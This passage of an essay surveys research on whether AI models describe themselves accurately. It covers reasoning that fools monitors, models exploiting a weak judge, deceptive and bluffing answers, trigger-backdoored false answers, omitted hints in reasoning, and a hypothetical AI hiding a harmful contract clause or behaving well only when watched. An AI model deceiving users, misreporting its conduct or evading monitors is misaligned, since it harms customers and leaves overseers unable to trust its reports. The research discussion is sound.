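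The reasoning also misled a monitor, an untrained copy of the same small model. The monitor caught many violations when it saw only the principles and the answer, but approved them after it also read the reasoning. The number of these mistakes grew during training. A larger monitor made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases.

Howe and Carroll distinguish whether a model "says what it thinks", meaning that its written reasoning reflects the process behind its answer, from whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A model could honestly report biased reasoning, as a self-deceiver would. But the copies may have settled on an answer first and then produced reasons for it, which would be closer to confabulation. The main experiments made this more likely because the instructions usually asked a copy for its preferred answer before it went through the principles. Without that step, the results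 were usually similar but less regular. The study used one small model and ran each experiment once.

### Paying for honesty separately

OpenAI has tried something like the Munich experiment's private, paid estimates with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After answering a user, the model is told to write a "confession", a report that lists what the answer should have done, whether it succeeded and where the model was unsure. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the original answer. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving (quoted in Willison, 2026).

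In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its 11-word first sentence as having 12 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That average includes cases where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have concealed or missed 22 per cent of its violations.

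OpenAI also trained a model with a weak, easily fooled judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this is because giving a true account is usually easier than inventing a false one that holds together. The company calls the work a proof of concept and did not train at large scale.

A contributor to an online discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that this will not work for every kind of confession, because when a model reports that its answer is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the answer. Self-deception makes the problem worse. OpenAI says that almost all the missed violations happened because the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake, and treats such errors as mostly harmless. But the claims worker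 who believes he is among the best three would also write that on a form that rewards only honesty, and a judge that knows no more than he does will reward him for it.

OpenAI has a related policy of hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work during reinforcement learning, so that the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning of the most advanced models, and the company considers its ability to monitor models a central part of that case. Despite the policy, graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety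 research group. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

### A changed answer or a changed self-model

Training for approval changes what models write, and in Howe and Carroll's study it also changed their written reasoning. Neither result shows that a model has acquired a flattering self-model and relies on it. The same words could come from a model that represents its abilities correctly and has learned which description people like, or from one with no stable view of its abilities.

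*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how easily people can read too much into such answers. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "done". Later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. If researchers repeat the conversation, allowing randomness only in the final answer, the model may give different numbers even though its internal state was identical in every run up to that point. It therefore cannot have chosen a particular number earlier. Similarly, a model's explanation of an answer need not describe anything that happened when it gave the answer.

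In experiments with two families of models, Shkolnikov also found direct evidence that what the listener knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. This looks more like impression management than self-deception, since the preference depends on the audience. He adds that even a mechanism that favours misleading people may come from the training data or the prompt, so it need not reflect the model's own aim.

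Researchers could test whether approval changes a self-model by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and also rewarding one of them when users like its description of its abilities. Both copies would then choose which tasks to attempt, with a penalty for failing. If the rewarded copy had only learned to describe itself more favorably, it would choose the same tasks as the other copy. If it had come to rely on that description, it would take on tasks it could not do.

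## Do current AI models describe themselves accurately?

Researchers can check an AI model's account of itself as they would check the claims worker's, by comparing it with a record of what the model does. Errors would be evidence of a flattering self-model only if they mostly made the model look better than it is, since random errors would sometimes make it look worse. If the model also holds the correct information somewhere else, its account is closer to a lie, or to self-deception in Trivers's theory, where the truth is kept unconscious, than to an honest mistake.

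### Disowning a deceptive answer

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred scenarios to several models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the scenarios put pressure on the model to mislead somebody. In some runs the researchers simply asked for an answer, and in others they told the model to give a false one. Another AI model read each response and the reasoning behind it and flagged the deceptive responses. Its flags largely agreed with human readers' judgements.

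The researchers then showed Qwen and GPT-OSS pairs of their own responses to the same scenario, one flagged and one not, without saying who wrote them. They asked each model which response it would be more likely to produce and told it not to consider ethics. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the flagged response.

| Scenarios | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical choices | 9% | 5% |
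| Conflicting motives and outside pressure | 31% | under 1% |
| Known facts | 14% | 2% |
| Disinformation | 56% | 3% |

Qwen and GPT-OSS both mostly disowned the deceptive response, except that Qwen's result on disinformation was indistinguishable from chance (63 trials, 95 per cent confidence interval 43 to 68 per cent). In a separate test, the researchers told each model that it had written a response and asked whether the response was deceptive. Qwen said yes for 92 per cent of the flagged responses and GPT-OSS for 97 per cent, and both rarely said yes for the unflagged ones.

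The models were probably right to say they would produce the honest response, even though they had also produced the one they judged dishonest. Every flagged response in these pairs came from a prompt that told the model to state a falsehood, and the researchers used a pair only if the model's response without that instruction had passed as honest. They also left the instruction out when they asked the model which response it would produce. A model that chose the honest response was therefore choosing what it had done without the instruction.

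One honest response doesn't prove that a model would usually be honest. Even when Qwen wasn't told to lie, the monitor flagged 27 per cent of its responses to the set containing the known-facts and disinformation scenarios. Qwen's predictions may therefore be somewhat too favourable in some places and too harsh in others, and the experiment can't show where.

Asad and colleagues also retrained Qwen to choose the harmful one of two options in nearly 22,000 scenarios. Afterwards it chose the flagged response in 48 per cent of trials on ethical choices and almost three quarters of those on conflicting motives. The training examples did not describe the model, yet its predictions about itself became less flattering. It still identified at least 95 per cent of the flagged responses as deceptive.

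### Defending an answer that the model rates as false

The same study looked for signs that models retain the correct answer while stating a different one. With each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. When the prompt told Qwen to give a false answer and asked for maximum certainty, its deceptive answers to the ethical scenarios averaged 0.85 for defence and 0.05 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

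A similar gap appeared when the models were not told to lie. Qwen and a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rated their flagged answers 0.22 to 0.49 lower for correctness than their unflagged ones, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower for defence. The low ratings mostly persisted in a new conversation containing only the question and the answer, where flagged answers averaged between 0.16 and 0.56 for correctness and unflagged answers between 0.77 and 0.81.

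So these models could often tell that what they had written was false. It is less clear whether they used that information while writing, because a model that rereads its answer can judge it afresh. The researchers trained probes that detected deceptive responses from the internal activity of Qwen and GPT-OSS while the models were judging those responses. The same probes did no better than random ones while the models were writing.

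A gap between the two ratings could help a model win approval. Readers preferred one of two deceptive answers in 47 comparisons, and in 37 of those they chose the one the model had rated easier to defend. This is closer to bluffing than to self-deception, since the model still rates the claim as false.

Other models in the study came closer to sincere error. Their makers had trained them to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87 of being correct, about as high as for their true ones. A monitor that relies on low ratings would miss such answers. Training can therefore make a model give false answers that it rates as probably correct, though these answers were about the world and not about the model.

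### Predicting how often they misbehave

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' self-knowledge against their measured behaviour. They ran nine models from six laboratories through nine sets of tests, and ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One set measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject.

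Across all the tests, the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. When researchers showed a model the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, it was 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's behaviour. The most advanced models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the estimate was too rough to rule out a small improvement.

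Similar behaviour across models does not explain this. The models largely found the same school subjects hard, but on tests of whether an AI agent follows a company's policies, up to 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models. The models seem to have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but very little knowledge of themselves.

Their self-descriptions were also too favourable. On the six sets where a high rate is harmful, predictions about "you" were about 15 percentage points lower than predictions about AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when the models could see the exact questions. On a test of ability, where a high rate is desirable, asking about "you" raised the prediction instead, so the models were not just giving lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it is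 weaker evidence than a planned test. However, they had correctly predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour.

Van Leeuwen's deceived husband would see the truth at once if it concerned another man's wife. The models also gave more realistic answers when the question was not about them. On one safety test, their predictions about themselves were flat denials, but their predictions about AI agents in general partly tracked which situations were riskier. The information they failed to use in predicting their own behavior was about AI assistants as a group. There is no evidence that they were hiding a record of their own conduct. They may have no such record, much as the claims worker has never opened the ranking.

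### Personality questionnaires

According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that language models, like people, answer personality questionnaires in ways that make them look good. The models scored higher on extraversion and lower on neuroticism. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a shift towards the desirable end of personality scales once models can infer that somebody is evaluating them.

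*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how much models' answers change when they try to look good. Nine models played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered 60 statements twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second set of answers was much more flattering. The difference shrank when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. The experiment shows that models can tell which answers look good, but not that they slant their answers without being asked. The models were also describing invented people rather than themselves.

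Studies that compare models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour find many errors but no consistent slant. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 statements about habits typical of AI models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with the judgements of 151 people who rated their writing. Models described their wordiness more accurately (0.40).

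*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions differed from their behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap was unflattering, with models often describing themselves as more prone to impulsive, emotional decisions than they were in concrete scenarios. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, models that rated themselves higher on a statement behaved less in line with it.

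*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers to detailed questionnaires predicted its behaviour in the same conversation about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. When the questionnaire and the behaviour came from separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but not for a measure of honesty. Within one conversation, a model can reread its answers and may simply stay consistent with them.

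There is some evidence that models suppress information about themselves. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* also describes work by Ye and colleagues in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them when asked indirectly. The models may hold these values, or the indirect questions may have prompted them to write like a different sort of speaker.

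### Reasons that leave out the cause

Models can also misdescribe why they gave an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to a question, for instance in its metadata. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings and praised their quality similarly failed to mention the stockings' position.

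Leaving out the hint could flatter the model, because an answer that seems reasoned out looks better than one taken from hidden data. To test whether this explains the omission, researchers would have to compare how often models leave out hints that are embarrassing to use and hints that are not, such as a suggestion from the user. Summerfield and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Nobody knows how often a model's reasoning leaves out innocent influences, so there is no baseline for judging whether 20 to 30 per cent is low.

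In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to write a haiku about a quark, then added that pattern while the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone. The text of the prompt stayed the same, but when asked to repeat the request word for word, the model said it was for a haiku about a quark. Models reported the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of six models and eight pairs of topics. In the four models whose poems Ou could score, 95 of 96 haikus were about the planted topic.

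Warnings hardly helped. When the prompt named the true topic, the models kept to that topic in only 3 per cent of cases. In its reasoning, one small model explained the conflict by inventing a story in which the user had been confused or had changed their mind. It did this in 8 per cent of runs after a vague warning and in 46 per cent after a warning that named the true topic.

The story is false and blames the user for the mistake, which could count as a slant in the model's favour. Ou suggests that training a model to be a polite assistant shapes its excuse. But the story is also a sensible inference from a corrupted record. If the model's internal activity represents a request for a quark poem but, according to the next line of the prompt, the user asked for a cellphone poem, the obvious explanation is that the user corrected the request. Almost nothing a model reads in training would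 suggest that somebody had altered its activity. The split-brain patient P.S. also reasoned sensibly from what his left hemisphere had seen.

The original request, which contained the true topic, was still in the prompt. The altered models' attention mechanisms gave it even more weight, but this had no effect on the answer. Sometimes the reasoning even identified the true topic as what the user wanted, then labeled it a slip and continued with the planted topic.

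### Can a model look inward?

Felix Binder and colleagues reported more hopeful results in *Looking Inward* (2024). According to *Don't Ask* (2026), they found that a model could predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on its outputs could, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the second model lacked. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions about themselves improved, but only for the kind of behaviour in the records. The training also changed how the models behaved, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models had no special insight into their own understanding of language.

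Other researchers ask whether models can report what is happening inside them now. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, Jack Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept, such as all-caps text, to a model's activity. He told the model that somebody might plant a "thought" in it and asked whether it noticed one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20 per cent of the planted concepts and almost never reported one that wasn't there.

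These reports may be partly accurate and partly invented. One model called the planted concept "overly intense", and the Anthropic paper warns that such details may be embellishments prompted by the question. *Latent Introspection* (2026) mentions evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matching change to their input text. A model may therefore detect that something is odd without identifying the change as internal.

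*Latent Introspection* also offers some of the clearest evidence that a model can hold accurate information that it doesn't report. When researchers planted concepts in an open model with 32 billion parameters, it denied by default that anything had happened, but the probabilities it assigned to possible answers showed that it had registered the change. This denial doesn't look like impression management, because admitting to a planted concept is no more embarrassing than denying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a little extra training let models detect up to 95.5 per cent of such interventions, which suggests that ordinary training gives them little practice in reporting on themselves.

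Smaller models do worse. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted patterns associated with pain, though these patterns need not involve any feeling. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the models never named pain. In the remaining combination, a model named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it had only the text.

### Chimps, actors and assistants

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often they would occur by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

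In AI research, the experimenter also shapes much of what a model says, since it produces nothing until somebody writes a prompt. Summerfield and colleagues add that models have no single identity and can play many roles. We learn nothing about an actor's own character from his convincing portrayal of a gangster. On this view, asking whether a model's self-report is true may be like asking whether what the gangster says about himself is true.

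Shkolnikov makes a related objection, that a false report can be systematic without being deceptive. In states where a false answer was possible, about one in five answers was false. Some of the false answers arose even though the model favoured the true one, because models usually pick their words partly at random. When the model favoured a false answer, ordinary incompetence could still explain it. His experiments also show that models can report a past choice accurately if there was one. When the prompt told the models which option was their secret choice, they later named its value correctly in all 160 cases.

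The assistant persona explains the favourable slant more simply than self-deception does. Developers train models to write as a helpful, harmless assistant, and such a character would say that it does not lie or give in to pressure. Models are also trained on many self-descriptions by people, most of whom describe themselves kindly. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, first-person questions on one safety test drew the same flat denial whichever model the question named. This suggests that the denial comes from the role a model takes when addressed as "you" and has little to do with its view of its own record.

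Even if the persona explanation is right, the favorable slant can still mislead people, just as a company misleads customers when it answers their complaints by reading out a glowing job description it wrote. But the explanation doesn't assume that training distorted the model's self-assessment, because the model may never have made one.

### Much error, some flattery, little about function

There is strong evidence across dozens of models that self-reports are unreliable, at least about general tendencies such as giving in to users. Models do better on narrower questions, such as how wordy they are or what the current conversation has determined. Many of the errors occur because models lack specific information about themselves, so their reports are closer to guesses than to distorted memories.

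The evidence that models describe themselves too favourably is weaker. The best comes from Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of models' answers about "you" with their answers about AI agents in general, because they also measured what the models did. Questionnaire results also suggest a favourable slant, but often without a measure of behaviour. Some models overstate their impulsiveness, and the retrained Qwen readily picked the deceptive response, so a favourable slant isn't a general rule.

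Almost none of this evidence bears on function, because the studies mostly test finished models and don't vary how much approval a self-description receives, as an experiment with two differently rewarded copies would. The closest evidence is Shkolnikov's finding that a model's preference for a deceptive answer depends on what the listener knows. The models played an AI trader that had used inside information and had to answer a question about it in a report to a manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points stronger in one model and 13 in another. But the difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The preference may also have come from the role the models were playing.

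## Do self-serving origins undercut the claim that awareness would make AI prosocial?

Current AI models describe themselves poorly, and engineers could try to fix this by building better self-models into them. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, wants engineers to build self-models so that machines will treat people with care. He thinks a machine with a model of its own attention would be aware in the sense that people are, and that machines need this awareness to be caring. But if social selection shaped human self-models partly to make a good impression, engineers who copy them might make machines better at impressing people without making them more caring.

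### From an apple to a safer machine

Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, proposes that the brain keeps a rough model of its own attention, the process by which it selects some signals for deeper processing. He compares this model, the attention schema, to the brain's model of the body, which helps control movement and lets a man say where his hand is with his eyes shut, but contains nothing about tendons or muscle fibres. The attention schema likewise contains nothing about neurons. So when a man holding an apple is asked about his mental relationship to it, he says that he is aware of it and that his awareness has no physical properties.

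Graziano stresses that he is explaining why a brain claims to have subjective experience and is so sure of it, not how a brain could really have it. The machine he has in mind would describe itself as aware and be as certain of it as people are.

His argument that such a machine would be safer has four steps:

1. The brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of it, and people say they are aware because this model describes them that way.
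2. The brain uses the same model to see awareness in other people and to predict what they will do.
3. An agent that sees others as aware will feel empathy for them, cooperate with them and avoid harming them.
4. A machine that sees awareness in itself and in people will therefore be safer than one that does not.

The human evidence for the first step is suggestive. People can direct attention to something they say they did not see, but their attention is then less stable and adapts less well, as expected if the brain were controlling it without a good model. Graziano and Webb (2015) argue in *The attention schema theory* that one advantage of the theory is that it explains how attention and awareness can fail to match, since a model can be inaccurate. Graziano says researchers need more experiments.

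For the second step, he points to the temporoparietal junction, a region at the side of the brain. Damage there can leave people unaware of everything on one side of space, and brain networks that pass through the region are active when people think about what others believe or feel. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, credits a paper by Graziano and Kastner with the idea that one mechanism underlies both abilities. But Graziano admits that the region is poorly understood, and two abilities can share a region without sharing a model.

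Nesterak's interview *Rethinking Consciousness* gives an everyday example of the second step. If I see you looking at a plate of cookies, I conclude that you are aware of them, and I can guess what you will do next. Graziano says we also use this shortcut on ourselves.

Graziano supports the third step mainly by arguing that care is impossible without this ability. In the 2017 paper he calls it the "root of empathy" and says that computers without it are sociopaths. He repeated the warning in a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, *Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths*. According to Futurism, the essay proposed a "reverse Turing test", in which a computer has to tell whether it is talking to a human or another computer. In a more recent podcast, which PRISM's *Michael Graziano* summarises, he called conscious AI a safer bet than "zombie AI" and said that models of self and others could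 make AI cooperative rather than merely compliant.

Even if care requires seeing others as aware, an agent may see them as aware and still not care. The claim that awareness leads to cooperation therefore needs separate evidence.

### Networks that predict themselves

Some of that evidence might come from artificial networks. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana, Graziano and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify images or text and also to predict the activity of their own inner layers. The networks became simpler, and more so when the researchers gave self-prediction more weight. A network can get better at predicting itself by learning more about itself or by becoming more predictable. People can do something similar, as when Anna makes it true that she loves hiking by going on hikes.

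*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports a preliminary result that agents learning tasks together did best when they used a model of attention to control their own attention.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested whether an attention schema makes a network better at reading others and easier for others to read. They trained small networks to tell pictures apart, such as golf balls from garbage trucks, and gave some of them the extra task of predicting their own attention. They recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of the records. A second network, the receiver, had to learn which records were genuine, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

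| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the sender's schema. The receiver's schema added about 10 points if the sender also had one, but less than 2 points if the sender did not. So the experiment is better evidence that a schema makes a network easier to read than that it makes a network better at reading others.

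The sender's advantage may also arise simply because scrambling is easier to spot in a record with more zeros. The schema predicted the network's attention but also switched some of it off completely, which put more zeros in these networks' records. Farrell and colleagues showed that a schema did not help networks learn a second picture-sorting task. That is evidence against a general benefit from extra complexity, but it does not test whether the zeros explain the sender's advantage.

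In their last experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing the other's choice, and both received the same reward:

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

A pair that colours 40 new pixels earns 20 if none overlap, 7.4 if one does, and 2.1 if five do, so a network does much better if it can predict where its partner will paint. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04, pairs with one schema 1.91, and pairs with none 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more, apparently because the partner had learned to predict it.

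These networks could not exploit each other, because every point went to both. If each had earned points only for its own pixels, the readable network in a mixed pair would probably have done worse. Farrell and colleagues think that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition. AE Studio, which funded the study, hopes for more than the study could show. Its *What's Consciousness?* describes the aim as a superintelligence "inclined to cooperate rather than exploit".

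Two later papers extend the claims more than the evidence, and neither repeats the cooperation experiments. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, write that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation, and suggest a route to "empathy by design". They credit Premakumar and colleagues with showing that networks become better at predicting others, but those networks classified images and text and had no partners to predict. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that self-prediction changes how a network is organised, and proposes that networks learn about themselves by changing their own parts and observing the consequences.

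Large language models may already have some control over their attention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed models off topic by altering their internal activity. One model began writing about body positions while answering a maths question, then returned to the question unprompted. The paper compares this to the way animals notice a distraction and refocus. This bears on the first step of Graziano's argument, but a model that can return to its task may still have no concern for anyone else.

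### What a pickpocket knows

Knowing what people notice is as useful for robbing them as for warning them. A pickpocket whose partner stops a tourist to ask for directions sees the tourist as aware of the map but not of the hand in his jacket. In Graziano's terms, the pickpocket is successfully using his attention schema on another person. Trivers may have done the same without noticing when he pocketed pens while talking to their owners.

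If Trivers and Kurzban are right, much of what people believe about themselves serves their standing with others, as the rise in confidence before the Munich interviews suggests. A machine that could model both itself and its audience might similarly learn which descriptions of itself the audience likes. On Graziano's theory it would also believe those descriptions, because a machine is "captive to its own information". Even a good lie detector would then miss the false ones, because the machine would not be lying.

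So a machine with an attention schema could be better at manipulating people and more sincere in its flattering view of itself. Graziano's defenders have several possible replies, some more successful than others.

### How much the origin matters

A trait's origin does not fix its present use. People play the piano with their hands, though hands did not evolve for that. The self-model's origins may also be less self-serving than the objection assumes. Graziano thinks that the attention schema began as a means of controlling attention and may be more than half a billion years old, which would make it far older than gossip or appraisals. Robots benefit from self-models without any audience. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, found that the more ways a robot could move, the more it gained from using a self-model instead of learning a task directly (R²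 = 0.90). An engineer could try to copy the part of the self-model that serves control and leave out the part that serves reputation.

AI systems can pick up self-flattery from human writing and from training that rewards approval, even though they did not evolve as humans did. The objection from self-serving origins therefore depends more on how these systems are trained than on human evolution.

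Farrell and colleagues speculate that one of the main evolutionary advantages of self-models, in animals too, may be that they make their owners more predictable and so better partners. The evidence on self-deception does not rule this out, because predictable people can still be wrong about themselves. The claims worker's colleagues may know when he will arrive and what he will say at his appraisal, even though he is wrong about his rank. An AI could likewise be easy to predict and still give a flattering account of itself.

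Another reply is that a model of attention is not a model of one's reputation. The attention schema represents what a system is focusing on, not how clever or kind the system is or how it ranks against others. Its known errors also seem to come from simplification rather than self-flattery. PRISM reports that Graziano prefers to call our picture of our own experience a "caricature" rather than an illusion. The picture leaves out neurons because controlling attention does not require representing them, and believing that one's mind is non-physical does not improve one's reputation.

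There is an important exception, because people judge one another by what they noticed. An employee who overlooked a warning usually gets less blame than one who read it and carried on. The claims worker who closes a case without checking a page does better to say that he missed it than that he skipped it. Reports about one's own attention are therefore especially useful excuses. If developers penalise an AI agent more for ignoring an instruction than for overlooking it, training could favour reports that the agent overlooked the instruction. If those reports came from an attention schema, training could also favour a schema that failed to register the instruction.

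The best reply is that a designer can choose pressures that evolution did not apply. Farrell and colleagues trained their networks to predict recorded attention, so they could score every prediction against the truth. Nobody could correct our ancestors' self-models that way. Training a schema only on this score does not reward it for pleasing an audience.

This works only if developers protect the schema from other pressures. An update that makes a model's answers more popular could also change the parts that represent its attention. OpenAI's experiment with confessions, in which a separate reward depends only on honesty, is one way to keep the pressures apart. But a designer who could choose good pressures may have commercial reasons to choose others, as with a sales agent whose owner pays for sales.

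### Seeing that someone is aware and caring about it

None of these replies deals with the pickpocket. He would be a problem even if awareness had evolved entirely for cooperation, because his skill is judging correctly what other people are aware of.

Graziano does discuss people who are aware and still treat others badly. He says that human sociopaths attribute consciousness to themselves but don't automatically perceive it in others, even if they know intellectually that other people have minds. He thinks half of the attention schema's range is impaired in them, but he cites no study for this, and it would not explain ordinary selfishness. Most of the people who flipped Batson's coin in private took the better task, though they knew somebody else would get the dull one, and there is no reason to think most of them were sociopaths.

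Graziano could answer that they would have behaved even worse if they had not seen the other person as aware. That may be true, but it makes awareness one condition for decent treatment, not a guarantee. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) considers the possibility that consciousness would make AI safer, quoting Graziano in support, but similarly argues that consciousness is necessary but not sufficient for empathy. A machine might also need a body like ours, an ability to work out what others think, or an equivalent of the brain cells thought to mirror other people's actions. He adds that even a well-meaning AI could decide to end humanity for reasons it considered benevolent.

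VanRullen and Graziano also mean different things by empathy. VanRullen defines it as sharing and understanding another's feelings, and by consciousness he means felt experience, which Graziano's theory does not claim to explain. According to PRISM, Graziano thinks current language models almost certainly lack real emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and sweating. If he is right, an attention schema might let such a model perceive a person's distress without feeling anything in response.

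A calculation with invented numbers shows why a better understanding of people can make an agent more dangerous. Suppose an AI sells insurance. An honest policy earns it 60 and benefits the customer by 40. A policy with a nasty clause earns it 100 and costs the customer 150, but the customer buys it only if he misses the clause, which happens with probability p. If he notices, neither gains anything. Let w be the weight the AI gives to the customer's interests compared with its own reward. It does better by hiding the clause when

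p(100 − 150w) > 60 + 40w.

An AI that gives the customer no weight sells the honest policy if customers miss the clause half the time, because hiding the clause then earns an average of only 50. If the AI learns to predict what customers will overlook and places the clause accordingly, p rises to 0.8 and hiding the clause earns an average of 80. The AI then becomes dishonest, although its motives have not changed.

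At this level of skill, the AI needs a w of at least 0.125 to stay honest. If it could make every customer miss the clause, it would need about 0.21. An AI that reads people better therefore has to care more about them to stay honest. An attention schema could raise p, and Graziano hopes it would also raise w. The colouring experiment could not test whether it raises w, because the reward formula gave both networks the same interests from the start.

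Graziano's strongest defence may be that machines will become good at reading people with or without an attention schema. Language models already learn to write sales pitches that suit their readers. If a schema adds some concern for others but little to that skill, including one is an improvement, and his warning about sociopathic machines applies to those we are already building. But this defence depends on the schema adding concern, which the experiments with self-modelling networks have not measured.

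The objection therefore undermines the third step of the argument, from seeing others as aware to cooperating with them, and with it the conclusion. It does not affect the claim that the brain models its own attention. It also relies on the claim that people use this model to understand others, since otherwise the pickpocket's awareness would not help him steal.

### What would make the proposal safe to rely on

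Researchers could start with the colouring game, rewarding each network only for its own pixels and letting it take pixels its partner was about to colour. They could then compare networks with and without a schema under shared and separate rewards. If networks with a schema took fewer of their partners' pixels even under separate rewards, that would give some support to Graziano's third step. If they cooperated more under shared rewards but took more under separate ones, the schema would be a skill that serves whatever the reward favours. Results from networks this small would be weak evidence about care, so the comparison would have to be repeated with capable language models that sell to, advise or negotiate with people who might miss something.

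The machine's reports about its attention would also need checking. Normandale and colleagues suggest finding the internal variable that seems to represent attention, altering it, and seeing whether the model's priorities and reports both change as predicted. This test should include cases that reflect badly on the model, such as instructions it registered and then broke. If its reports are less accurate in these cases than in those that reflect well on it, either its attention schema or its way of reporting on that schema is biased. Developers would have to repeat the test after any training on human approval, since that training might make an accurate schema inaccurate.

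Passing Graziano's reverse Turing test would not be enough to show that an AI is prosocial. A swindler can tell a person from a machine, and has good reason to. An AI with the same ability could pass the test and still behave well only when it judged that a person was watching.
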